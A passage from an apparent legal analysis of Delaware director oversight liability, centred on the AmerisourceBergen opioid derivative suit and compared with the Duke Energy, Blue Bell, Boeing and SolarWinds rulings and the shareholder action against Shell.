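In early 2013, AmerisourceBergen considered an alliance with Walgreens that would add more than 8,000 pharmacies and increase orders for controlled substances by 213%. Walgreens agreed to pay an $80 million fine to settle allegations that it had negligently let painkillers reach the illegal market. In response to the extra business, AmerisourceBergen added two people to its five-person diversion-control team and two to its four-person investigations group.

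Selling more opioids to licensed pharmacies was legal. The shareholders alleged that AmerisourceBergen expanded its riskiest business without expanding the controls the law required, and then loosened those controls in 2015.

The company monitored pharmacies' orders using thresholds. *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), a federal appeal decision about the same company, describes how AmerisourceBergen set them. Each threshold was three times the pharmacy's average monthly purchases of a drug over the previous four months. Staff held any order that reached the threshold and decided whether it was suspicious. A pharmacy could therefore nearly triple its usual purchases before staff reviewed its orders. Under the revised rules of 2015, the company updated the thresholds every year from each customer's consumption over the previous twelve months,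 and the system flagged an order only if it set off two triggers instead of one. A pharmacy could presumably raise its own limit by buying too much for a year.

The number of orders that the company reported as suspicious then collapsed:

| Year | Orders reported as suspicious | Share of all orders | All orders placed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24,103 | 0.177% | 13.6 |
| 2014 | 14,003 | 0.067% | 20.8 |
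| 2015 | 1,892 | 0.008% | 22.6 |
| 2016 | 139 | 0.0006% | 24.1 |
| 2017 | 176 | 0.0007% | 24.3 |
| 2018 | 489 | 0.002% | 26.5 |
| 2019 | 1,091 | 0.004% | 27.0 |

In 2013 the company reported about one order in 560. In 2016 it reported 139 of 24,067,791 orders, or about one in 173,000. (The opinion gives the share for both 2016 and 2017 as 0.0001%, but the counts give the higher figures shown here.)

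The shareholders argued that the only purpose of the 2015 revision was to produce this result. The figures only partly support them, because reports had already fallen by 42% in 2014, so the revision was not the only cause. A comparison in a 2018 Senate report makes it hard to believe that the count was low because there were few suspicious orders to find. Between 2012 and 2017, AmerisourceBergen shipped 650 million doses of opioids to Missouri and reported 224 suspicious orders there. A competitor that shipped a comparable amount reported about 75 times as many.

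### What the directors heard

The shareholders also had to connect these numbers to the board. They alleged that business staff gave only two presentations on diversion control to any board committee between 2010 and 2017. At a meeting in late 2012, the audit committee learned that the company had reported 13,712 suspicious orders over four years, out of an average of 215 million order lines. It also learned that the internal audit team was less than a third of the average size at other Fortune 500 companies. Neither the committee nor the full board asked for any change.

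In early 2015, Zimmerman and a colleague gave the committee its next update, a fifteen-minute presentation on the revised rules. They did not say how many suspicious orders the company was reporting. A few months later, outside consultants reviewed the monitoring programme and found too few staff and too little training, and according to the shareholders the company changed nothing. Internal auditors did not review the anti-diversion controls between 2010 and mid-2017. In 2017 a director asked for a briefing on the subject, apparently the first director to do so, and the board spent twenty minutes on it that August.

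Rare briefings are difficult evidence for the shareholders to use, because directors can answer that nobody told them. The shareholders replied that the directors had plenty of other warnings. In 2012 the directors learned that the DEA had suspended the licence of a competitor's Florida distribution centre, and that federal prosecutors in New Jersey had demanded documents about AmerisourceBergen's own monitoring. In 2014 the audit committee heard that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company's outside auditor. In early 2017 the company paid West Virginia $16 million to settle a suit over its opioid shipments. Congressional reports followed in 2018, and by 2019 the company faced about 1,800 federal cases and 270 state cases.

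Some of the allegations concerned attitudes inside the company. In 2011 Zimmerman sent senior colleagues a song parody that portrayed people addicted to opioids as hillbillies travelling to Florida for pills, and weeks later he warned by email of an "exodus of Pillbillies" into neighbouring states. The company later made him chief compliance officer. In 2018 Collis told a congressional subcommittee that he had never heard of a pharmacy in Beckley, West Virginia, that was the source of 394 suspicious orders between 2012 and 2015. Such emails and testimony make it easier to believe that the people running the compliance programme did not take it seriously, but they don't prove what the other directors knew.

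### Getting the company's records

The AmerisourceBergen shareholders had more evidence than ClientEarth, which had to argue its case largely from what Shell had published. They based their complaint largely on the company's own books and records, according to Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2023).

The shareholders got these records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. AmerisourceBergen refused their request, so they went to court. The company argued that they had to show wrongdoing that could support a successful lawsuit. In January 2020 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected that argument. He held that shareholders need only a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing to investigate it, and that the many government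 investigations and lawsuits against the company gave them one. He ordered AmerisourceBergen to hand over formal board materials and let the shareholders question a company representative about what other records existed. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling that December.

Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Before then, judges decided case by case which records a shareholder needed and sometimes ordered companies to produce emails. The amended Section 220 lists the records a shareholder can inspect, including the charter and bylaws, board and committee minutes, materials given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken", recent financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must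 relate specifically to that purpose. A judge can order other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential.

The AmerisourceBergen shareholders could probably still have obtained much of what they needed about the board, since minutes would show how long a briefing lasted and whether anyone asked for changes. But an oversight claim usually concerns inaction. If managers show a committee slides and the committee does nothing, the company could argue that it didn't provide the slides in connection with any action.

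Emails between managers are harder to get under the amended law. The AmerisourceBergen shareholders took some of their most damaging material from lawsuits brought by others. This included a 2013 document of "Sales Talking Points" for staff to use with pharmacies approaching their reporting thresholds. Shareholders of a company that nobody else has sued would not have that source.

### The 2022 dismissal

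The directors asked Laster to dismiss the suit. They argued that the company had a monitoring system, repeatedly improved it and reported on it to the board, and that the board responded diligently to the investigations and lawsuits. They also argued that the shareholders had sued too late, but Laster rejected that argument in a separate ruling.

In December 2022 he decided that the complaint supported two competing accounts. In the first, the directors knew that the company was reporting very few suspicious orders and understood that the revised rules were meant to produce that result. They then made only a show of oversight, holding back any reforms to trade for a settlement. In the second, the directors believed that the system was lawful and so saw no reason to change it.

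Laster thought both theories were well pleaded, since plaintiffs get the benefit of reasonable inferences at this stage. He counted more than seventy subpoenas, settlements, lawsuits, congressional reports and other warnings, and wrote that the directors "did not just see red flags; they were wrapped in them." The directors apparently did not respond to these warnings before the 2021 settlement of the opioid litigation, which supported the oversight claim. The decisions that led to the 2015 revision, and the choice to keep it in place for six years, supported the Massey claim.

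Laster dismissed the suit anyway because of a ruling in another case. In July 2022, after the shareholders had answered the motion to dismiss, David Faber, a federal judge in West Virginia, ruled that AmerisourceBergen and two other distributors had substantially complied with the Controlled Substances Act. Both of the shareholders' theories depended on the directors knowing that the company was breaking the law. Laster reasoned that he could no longer infer such knowledge once a court had found after a full trial that the company was not breaking it. In his view, the directors then faced no substantial likelihood of liability and could fairly decide whether the company should sue, so the shareholders should have made a demand on the board before suing.

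A week later the US Department of Justice sued AmerisourceBergen, alleging that the company had broken the Act on a massive scale and had intentionally designed the 2015 rules to flag fewer orders. The shareholders asked Laster to reconsider, and in March 2023 he refused. He held that the filing of the government's suit was new evidence rather than the "newly discovered" evidence the court's rules require, and that its contents only repeated what the shareholders' complaint already alleged.

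His approach is attractive because Faber had heard 70 witnesses, whereas the complaint's allegations were untested, and it seems odd to let a suit go ahead on the premise that a company broke the law when a judge has just found that it did not. But Faber had attributed his finding largely to the plaintiffs' failure to prove their case, which does not show that there was no violation. His ruling also concerned shipments to one county, while the shareholders were complaining about a national system.

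### The 2023 reversal

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster on 18 December 2023. The main issue was judicial notice, the rule that lets a judge accept something without proof because no reasonable person would dispute it. Delaware has separate rules for taking notice of facts and of law, which includes the decisions of other courts. Laster had relied on the rule about law because Faber's ruling was a federal court decision. Traynor called this a category error, because a decision can establish a legal principle, but whether AmerisourceBergen had complied with the Act was a question of fact, as Faber himself had said.

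The rule about facts did not help either, because it covers only facts that are beyond reasonable dispute, and the shareholders disputed this one. The doctrine that binds parties to findings from an earlier case has its own conditions, and nobody claimed that the shareholders, who had taken no part in the West Virginia trial, met them. Laster had called Faber's findings persuasive and not binding. Traynor replied that Laster had in practice treated them as binding, because they were the only reason the shareholders lost.

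Traynor also found a problem with timing, because a Delaware judge decides whether a demand would have been futile as of the date the shareholder sues. By Laster's own analysis, at least half of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability in December 2021, and a ruling six months later could not change that. Traynor allowed that some later events might matter, such as the plaintiff selling its shares or becoming bound by another court's ruling.

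The directors argued that they should win even without the West Virginia ruling, and Traynor rejected each of their reasons:

- **Vague rules.** They said that the definition of a suspicious order was too vague for a low reporting rate to show that they knew of illegality. Traynor answered that any doubt should have cleared up by 2017 at the latest, when they faced a barrage of warnings.
- **No finding of liability.** They said that no court had held the company liable and that it had never admitted liability. Traynor agreed with Laster that a settlement or a regulator's warning can show that directors knew, or should have known, of a violation.
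- **Expert advice.** They said that numerous legal experts had told the board that the system complied with the law, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on experts in good faith. Traynor thought that the number of warnings, together with the reforms in the 2021 settlement, made it reasonable to infer that they had known of the defects for years.
- **Deterrence.** They said that letting the suit proceed would discourage companies from defending lawsuits and people from becoming directors. Traynor saw no reason why companies with good defences would stop using them.

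The argument about expert advice would probably have been the directors' best at trial. If board papers showed that competent lawyers had studied the monitoring rules and approved them, it would be hard to prove that the directors knew the rules were illegal. The concern about deterrence is also more reasonable than Traynor allowed. A company that thinks an accusation is wrong may want to contest it without changing its practices, which can look from outside like ignoring a warning. But it is harder to explain how a board could receive more than seventy warnings and see reports fall to 139 in a year without asking why.

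It is unclear whether the directors ever saw that figure. The table of reported orders dates from years later, and in its account of the August 2017 meeting, the Supreme Court does not say that anyone gave them the 2016 number. But Laster interpreted the reports the board received as showing how few orders the company was identifying. A trial would have had to settle which figures the directors received and when.

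In reversing, the Supreme Court decided only that the complaint was good enough to proceed. Traynor called it reasonable to infer that the directors had consciously done nothing, though he said this was not the only reasonable inference, and left the question to the exchange of evidence and, if necessary, a trial. The parties settled in 2025 before trial, so no court found that AmerisourceBergen's directors had breached a duty.

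The Supreme Court also left open whether the company must have broken the law. In their brief, the shareholders argued that directors who choose weaker compliance despite red flags act in bad faith even if the company turns out not to have violated the statute. Traynor did not address the argument. Laster's reasoning implied that a violation is required, since he treated the finding of compliance as defeating both theories.

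### What became of the West Virginia ruling

In their brief, the shareholders had asked what would happen if a Delaware judge relied on Faber's ruling and an appeal court then overturned it, which is what happened. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, first asked West Virginia's highest court a question about state law, which that court declined to answer in May 2025. According to Dechert, the law firm that defended the directors, the state judges thought any answer would be advisory. On 28 October 2025 the Fourth Circuit vacated Faber's judgment and sent the case back to him.

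Faber had ruled that West Virginia's public nuisance law did not apply to sellers of prescription drugs and that the distributors had complied with their duty to report suspicious orders. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that the Fourth Circuit reversed both rulings. Judge Barbara Keenan wrote that Faber had misconstrued the distributors' duties under the Controlled Substances Act and that the error had materially affected his analysis of their conduct.

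Keenan also described evidence that fits the shareholders' account. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 orders above the threshold at one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them as suspicious. An employee warned pharmacies that were near their limits and offered them the chance to request higher ones. Other evidence favoured the company, which had shown its monitoring programme to the DEA. The agency did not object to the design.

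Faber reconsidered the case and ruled for the distributors again on 18 November 2026, in a 243-page opinion. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes his view that doctors acting mostly in good faith had prescribed too many opioids, and that the distributors filled bulk orders from pharmacies without seeing individual prescriptions. He did not think the volume of opioids alone could make the distributors' conduct unreasonable. Law360's *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal* (Varona, 2026) reports a further ground, that he found no proof that drugs had been diverted while under the distributors' control. A lawyer for the city and county said they would appeal.

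In Maryland, a jury found AmerisourceBergen, by then renamed Cencora, and another distributor liable for contributing to Baltimore's opioid crisis. But the state's Supreme Court vacated the $153 million judgment in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Maryland Supreme Court vacates Baltimore’s $153 million opioid verdict, sends case back*. The court relied on another recent ruling that sharply limited the use of public nuisance law in opioid cases, so its decision is weak evidence of how the company had behaved.

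The directors could have used rulings like Faber's at a trial of the shareholders' suit. If a federal judge twice thought that the company had behaved reasonably, it is easier to believe that the directors thought so too. But public nuisance cases depend on whether a company's conduct was unreasonable and caused harm in a particular place. None of these courts had to decide what the directors knew about the company's compliance across the country before they settled in 2021, which is what the shareholders' suit depended on.

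## Lawful danger and illegal danger: how courts have drawn the line

Directors may have their company take a lawful risk, even one that could gravely harm other people, but they may not knowingly have it break the law. Delaware's business judgment rule protects a decision to take a lawful risk but not a decision to break the law.

Many cases fall between the two, such as when a company breaks the law without its directors' knowledge, or when the directors know of a violation and are trying, perhaps badly, to end it. Delaware directors usually escape liability in these cases too, because a shareholder must show bad faith, and a mistake or a failed attempt to fix a violation is not bad faith.

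Judges justify the distinction by arguing that courts can assess legal compliance more fairly than business decisions. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, repeats an earlier judge's remark that business risks are "shades of gray" while legal compliance risks are "black and white". A business problem may have several defensible answers, and after a disaster a judge will be tempted to think the directors chose the wrong one. A statute sets the standard in advance. The contrast is a little overstated, because the meaning of a legal standard can also be disputed. AmerisourceBergen's directors argued that nobody could say exactly what a suspicious order was.

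The case judges usually cite for this distinction concerns financial losses rather than safety. After Citigroup lost heavily on subprime mortgages in the financial crisis, shareholders accused its directors of ignoring warnings, most of them public signs that the housing market was failing. Holding the mortgages was legal, and the Court of Chancery dismissed these oversight claims in 2009. The judge thought monitoring business risk was "fundamentally different" from monitoring legal compliance, though he conceded that it was tempting to give directors the same duty for both.

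Five later Delaware rulings concern companies that endangered other people:

| Ruling | Danger | Law in play | What the board knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2009 | Mortgage losses | None broken | Public signs of a failing market | Dismissed |
| Duke Energy, 2017 | Toxic coal ash in a river | Clean Water Act | Leaks and alleged violations, with managers' plans for dealing with them | Dismissed, with one dissent |
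| Blue Bell, 2019 | Contaminated ice cream, three deaths | Food-safety law | Allegedly nothing, because no reports reached it | Allowed to proceed |
| Boeing, 2021 | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Aviation-safety law | Allegedly little, because it had no system for aircraft safety | Allowed to proceed |
| SolarWinds, 2022 | Hackers reached customers through its software | No binding rule broken | One committee briefing in 26 months | Dismissed |
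| Boeing, 2026 | Panel blew off in flight, eight minor injuries | Aviation-safety law | Regular, detailed reports, some of them about violations | Dismissed |

Citigroup and SolarWinds fit the distinction easily. Duke Energy and the second Boeing suit are harder to fit, because the directors won even though both companies had legal trouble.

### Duke Energy and the board that had a plan

In February 2014 a stormwater pipe broke beneath a waste pond at a Duke Energy power station in North Carolina, releasing 27 million gallons of coal-ash slurry and wastewater into the Dan River. Duke had never inspected the pipe, though a station manager had recommended a $20,000 camera inspection in 2011 and again in 2012. Three Duke subsidiaries pleaded guilty to nine misdemeanours of negligence under the federal Clean Water Act and paid $102 million in fines.

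Shareholders sued Duke's directors for knowingly letting the company pollute. Board papers they had obtained showed that the directors knew about leaks from its ash ponds. In December 2012 an executive told a board committee that metals had leached from some of the ponds into groundwater. In August 2013 the whole board heard that every ash pond exceeded some groundwater standard, and that opponents were calling the leaks illegal discharges. It also heard about a proposed settlement with the state regulator, in which Duke, then earning about $2.5 billion a year, would pay a $99,000 fine and agree to a timetable for compliance. Environmental groups had been preparing their own suits, which the Clean Water Act bars if a regulator is already prosecuting diligently.

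In the Delaware Supreme Court's *City of Birmingham Retirement and Relief System v. Good* (2017), Justice Seitz wrote for the majority that Duke Energy had plainly violated environmental laws. He then asked whether the directors had known about the violations and ignored them. The board's slides described leaks, but they also described monitoring, repairs and plans to close ponds, so he could not infer that the board had consciously done nothing. The shareholders also argued that Duke had colluded with a lenient regulator. Seitz replied that a company may cooperate with such a regulator to limit its costs, so the shareholders needed facts showing that the collusion was illegal and that the board knew of it. Duke's settlement with the regulator also needed a judge's approval after public comment.

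Leo Strine, who had written the Massey opinion in 2011 and was now Chief Justice, dissented. He thought the shareholders did not have to prove collusion before seeing the company's internal evidence. They only had to allege facts suggesting that Duke was knowingly breaking the law and taking steps it knew to be inadequate, in the belief that a friendly regulator would accept them. He pointed out that Duke and its affiliated donors had spent over $1.4 million on state politics, and that the governor who oversaw the regulator had worked for Duke for 28 years. The board allegedly also knew that some ponds were operating without the required permits. The regulator abandoned the settlement when the spill brought publicity, which Strine took as a sign that the settlement had not been serious.

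Strine and the majority agreed that the directors knew about the pollution. In a footnote, he wrote that they disagreed about whether that knowledge cleared the directors or should make a judge more suspicious. More generally, according to a lawyer at the firm Morris James in *City of Birmingham Retirement and Relief System v. Good* (2017), board minutes will rarely record bad conduct without also promising to correct it, and nobody can tell from the minutes alone how sincere the promise is.

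The majority was right that a lenient regulator is not evidence of a crime. But its approach lets a board protect itself by recording a plan, even if the violations continue for years. Strine's approach would let more suits reach the stage where shareholders can read managers' emails, and some innocent directors would have to defend themselves.

### Blue Bell, Boeing and the board that nobody told

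Directors might respond to such rulings by trying not to know. The Delaware Supreme Court dealt with that possibility in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The opinion's opening records that the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. VanHofwegen, in a case summary for law students also titled *Marchand v. Barnhill*, says that managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and that the minutes of that year's board meetings mentioned none of them.

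Because the directors had apparently received no warnings they could have ignored, the shareholder alleged that they had never set up a way to receive them. Strine, writing for the court this time, let the claim proceed. The directors said that the company complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. Strine answered that this showed managers meeting standard legal requirements, not that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety. A board must make a good-faith effort to have some monitoring system of its own, and if it makes no such effort, its ignorance is no defence.

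Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. As Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier describe the ruling in *Artificial Intelligence*, the board had an audit committee that looked at risk in general but no defined reporting system for aircraft safety. Zurn refused to dismiss the claim and accepted the allegation that the directors had ignored the warning of the first crash. The directors then settled, and Boeing reorganised its safety oversight.

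The reforms faced a test on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Boeing factory workers had removed four bolts so that defective rivets could be replaced, and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and they closed the panel without a quality inspection or a record of the removal. Federal regulators later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, and the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement that settled a criminal charge over the earlier crashes.

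Boeing shareholders sued again. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes their theory that a company that fails, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability. But the reforms helped the directors. The board now discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders had obtained the reports these directors received, and used 95 pages of their complaint to present them as red flags.

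Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. Many of the reports concerned ordinary business problems, such as inexperienced workers and late or defective parts. Others, such as those on debris left inside aircraft, had no connection with the accident. She wrote that a red flag must point to a violation of law or an approaching disaster, and must resemble what later went wrong. She also worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting, which the law is supposed to encourage, into evidence of disloyalty.

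The reports about stamping were the hardest to explain away. Workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a required step, and some were stamping incorrectly. In 2023 managers told the directors that the number of violations had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn decided that the board did not need to intervene, because managers were investigating the causes and had introduced new training. As in the Duke Energy case, directors who knew of a continuing violation were protected because the company was trying to correct it.

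The shareholders also argued, citing Massey, that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and legally. But they did not claim that the targets themselves broke any law, and according to their own complaint, the company postponed production increases when defects required it. Zurn therefore treated the targets as business decisions.

Law firms disagree about how much the ruling changed. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes it as a restatement of settled law at a useful moment, when other states are telling companies that Delaware is too hard on directors. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, see narrower liability than before. The two Boeing rulings are consistent, since the board in the first case had no safety reporting system and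 the board in the second had an elaborate one. Zurn did not settle how long a board can keep accepting reports that a remedy isn't working before doing so becomes bad faith.

### Does "mission critical" include dangers that no law covers?

In the Blue Bell case, Strine described food safety as "mission critical", and lower courts have since used the phrase for hazards that threaten a company's whole business, such as contamination for a company that makes only ice cream or crashes for an aircraft manufacturer. Directors must watch such risks more closely than others.

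Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed safety regulation, so neither case required a judge to decide whether the duty extends to a hazard that no law addresses. That question came up in the SolarWinds case. The company sold software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers may have installed, including US government departments. The share price fell almost 40%, and shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity.

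The SolarWinds board had a poor record on cybersecurity. A committee heard one briefing on the subject, in February 2019, and the full board did not discuss it between October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020. In 2019 an outsider warned technical staff that the company was using the password "solarwinds123". But the shareholders could not identify a law that SolarWinds had broken. The Securities and Exchange Commission's guidance on disclosing cyber risk and the New York Stock Exchange's guidelines did not require the company to secure its software in any particular way.

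In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. He accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for a company that sells online software. He declined to decide whether directors can be liable for failing to oversee a mission-critical risk when the company has broken no law, because the board had at least a minimal reporting system and had not ignored clear warnings. He also wrote that he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable for bad faith over a business risk alone, though no Delaware case had yet found directors liable on that basis. Eichenberger and colleagues therefore go too far when they take him to have required a violation of law.

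A shareholder who wanted to extend the duty to lawful dangers could start from the Blue Bell ruling, which Strine based on the board's failure to make any effort. A judge can ask whether a board had some way of hearing about a lethal hazard without deciding how much of the hazard was acceptable, so the hindsight objection that defeated the Citigroup shareholders is weaker here. A lawful disaster can also ruin a company as thoroughly as an unlawful one. Zurn's definition of a red flag leaves some room for the extension, because it includes signs that a company is heading for disaster as well as signs that it is breaking the law.

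*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's ethics centre, reads the SolarWinds ruling as recognising a category of mission-critical risk that does not depend on binding law. A risk falls into this category when the company relies heavily on the thing at risk, the threat is widespread, and non-binding rules or industry standards point to a duty to act. The post suggests that some AI dangers could be the extreme hypothetical Glasscock had in mind, but it builds the category from remarks in a case that the shareholders lost.

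The argument against extending oversight liability to lawful dangers rests on the meaning of bad faith. A director who ignores a legal requirement knows what he is failing to do. If no law covers a danger, it is harder to say that the board knew what it had to do and deliberately did not do it. Glasscock observed that successful oversight claims had historically involved a company's violation of law. An earlier case against the drug developer Clovis Oncology did go forward, but the court still separated oversight of business risk from oversight of legal compliance. Without that limit, shareholders could sue directors for poor oversight after any large loss, and judges would again be reviewing how companies take risks.

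The cases decided so far support the narrower answer. The wider answer is most plausible for a board that knew its product could kill many people but never set up a way to receive reports of the danger, because that board would have made no effort to oversee it. It is much less plausible for a board that studied a lawful danger and accepted it, which would be the Citigroup case with higher stakes.

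### The dispute over social and environmental harm

Legal scholars have debated the same boundary in environmental and social policy. In a 2021 essay, written after he had left the bench, Strine and his co-authors Kirby Smith and Reilly Steel proposed that companies treat their environmental, social and employee policies as an extension of legal compliance. A company that aims to pollute less than the law allows will seldom exceed the legal limit, and the same committees can monitor both compliance and these policies. The proposal was mainly advice to boards on organising their work, and would not by itself make directors liable for lawful pollution.

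Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, opposed any extension of the Caremark duty. He considers the duty itself a mistake and thinks courts would compound it by applying it to environmental and social goals. The reasoning in Citigroup supports his position, because how much a company should spend on cutting lawful emissions is a question about money and priorities, with no legal standard for a judge to apply.

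The two sides disagree less than they seem to when the harm is already illegal. If a company is dumping coal ash without a permit, the board should already be trying to find out under its existing duty, and Strine's approach gives it another reason to do so. The serious disagreement is over harm that is severe but lawful. Supporters can argue that the law often lags behind a danger, and that a company may pay heavily once the law catches up, as Duke Energy did when regulators tightened the rules after the spill. Opponents can argue that predicting such changes is also a business judgment, which describes ClientEarth's complaint about Shell fairly well.

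More recent writing has focused on how large the existing duty has become. In posts listed on the *duty of oversight* page of Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman argued in September 2026 that Caremark has become "oversized". He began with the $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's directors to reach trial. The trial began in July 2025, and the case settled almost at once. The claim concerned alleged violations of an order protecting users' privacy, so even the case that went furthest was about breaking legal rules.

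In October 2026 Robert Rhee divided corporate bad faith into four kinds: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, failure of oversight, and waste of corporate assets. He separates Massey claims (knowing violation of law) from Caremark claims (failure of oversight), whereas the Delaware Supreme Court treated both as oversight claims in AmerisourceBergen. Separating them could help supporters of a wider duty, because if knowingly breaking the law is a separate wrong, a failure of oversight need not always involve illegality.

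### Why the Shell and AmerisourceBergen suits ended differently

The distinction between lawful and unlawful danger explains most of the difference between the two suits. ClientEarth accused Shell's directors of running a lawful oil business unwisely, while AmerisourceBergen's shareholders accused its directors of knowing that the company was breaking a federal law on reporting suspicious orders. The only legal obligation in ClientEarth's case was the Dutch order, and Trower found no good evidence that the directors intended to disobey it.

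The Citigroup ruling suggests that ClientEarth would also have lost in Delaware, where the business judgment rule would have stood in its way. English law was more generous on the main point because it allowed a claim for negligence, though English procedure hurt ClientEarth, which had no equivalent of Delaware's right to inspect board papers and had to pay Shell's costs. It is harder to guess how the AmerisourceBergen claim would have fared in London. English directors who knowingly had their company break the law would probably be in breach of duty, but the shareholders might never have obtained the documents to show it.

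The stage of the proceedings matters more. Both courts ruled before trial, but at that stage a Delaware judge reads a shareholder's allegations more generously than Trower read ClientEarth's evidence. The shareholders of Duke Energy and Boeing had the same advantage as AmerisourceBergen's, however, and still lost.

The most serious alternative explanation for these results is the quality of the evidence. ClientEarth relied on its own lawyer's statement, while AmerisourceBergen's shareholders had company records. But the shareholders in the Duke Energy and second Boeing suits also had board papers, which helped the directors by showing that managers were reporting both problems and remedies. AmerisourceBergen's papers showed rare briefings and a revision that allegedly weakened the controls. A change of judges is not needed to explain the results, since Justice Traynor joined the majority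 that dismissed the Duke Energy suit and six years later wrote the opinion that revived the AmerisourceBergen suit.

Each new subpoena or settlement made it harder to believe that AmerisourceBergen's directors thought the company was obeying the law. But more proof of the harm from climate change would have done little to help ClientEarth's case, because Trower already accepted that Shell faced a serious risk.

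## Harm to the public and loss to the company

When a derivative claim succeeds, the court orders the directors to compensate the company for its losses. Harm to other people counts only if it has cost the company money, through fines, damages, settlements, a lost licence or lost customers. Otherwise, a company can profit from a danger to the public and its shareholders will have no loss to recover.

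The same is true in England, even though section 172 mentions the community and the environment, so ClientEarth had to argue about Shell's future profits rather than about floods and heatwaves.

### How overdose deaths became a company loss

In its AmerisourceBergen opinion, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that opioid overdoses had killed hundreds of thousands of people over the last few decades, and called the deaths "an incalculable human loss." The deaths by themselves cost AmerisourceBergen nothing. The company earned money on the pills and, according to the shareholders, sought more business from the pharmacies most likely to supply the illegal market.

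Cities, counties and states sued the drug companies to recover what they had spent on ambulances, addiction treatment and policing. By 2019 AmerisourceBergen faced more than 2,000 cases. In 2021 it joined two other wholesalers and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson in a settlement worth up to $26 billion. Its share was more than $6 billion. The two shareholders who then sued its directors complained of "billions of dollars of fines and harm" to the company and of serious threats to its distribution licences, without which it could not sell controlled drugs.

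US agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety regulation. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion, and the $26 billion settlement is 2.6% of that. The comparison is crude, because these four companies did not cause every death and other defendants paid too. Still, families and local governments probably bore most of the loss without compensation.

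A company's liability for public harm also depends on law that has nothing to do with directors. The West Virginia city and county that sued AmerisourceBergen lost at trial in 2022, and although an appeals court overturned that judgment in 2025, they have yet to win any damages. If every government's suit had failed, just as many people would have died, but the company would have spent little beyond its legal fees, so its shareholders could have proved the same misconduct and recovered almost nothing.

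When shareholders do win, the money goes to the company that distributed the drugs, and the families of the dead get none of it.

### An example with invented numbers

Opioid distribution harmed people over years in which the company kept trading and could pay. A sudden disaster could do far more damage than the company responsible is worth. The company and figures in the following example are imaginary.

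The company is worth $500 billion. Its directors are considering a lawful decision that would add $20 billion to its value but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing the public $10 trillion. The expected harm to the public is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the gain.

But the company cannot lose $10 trillion. Even if courts held it liable for all the damage, its money would run out at $500 billion, and its shareholders, who have limited liability, would owe nothing more. So the company's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Set against a gain of $20 billion, the decision still pays, with an expected profit of $15 billion. (A bankrupt company would lose the new $20 billion as well, which raises the expected loss to $5.2 billion.)

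Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Someone who cannot pay for all the damage they might do has too little reason to avoid it. In this example, the decision is worthwhile for the company if the chance of disaster is below about 4%, but the expected harm to the public outweighs the gain once the chance exceeds 0.2%. Between those figures, a board that considers only the company will go ahead even though the expected harm is greater than the gain. Any harm beyond $500 billion also has no effect on the company's calculation. If the public stood to lose $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be $5 billion.

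The example leaves out any benefit to the company's customers. If that benefit came to more than $80 billion, the decision might be worth the risk even for the public. But the company would probably lose less than the example assumes, because victims have to prove that it caused their losses and the law gives no remedy for some kinds of harm.

Company law does not force the directors to take the gamble. The business judgment rule protects a cautious board if it can connect its caution to the company's interests, but it also protects a board that goes ahead. If the disaster happened and someone sued on the company's behalf, the directors could use the calculation above as evidence that they had considered the risk and acted in the company's interest. Even if they lost, they could not pay $500 billion.

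### Shareholders who own the whole market

Most shareholders in large companies also own shares in many other companies. If the imaginary disaster wiped $2.5 trillion off the value of other listed companies, the expected loss across the market would be $30 billion (1% of $3 trillion, including the company itself), against a gain of $20 billion. An investor with a stake in all of these companies would therefore want the directors to refuse.

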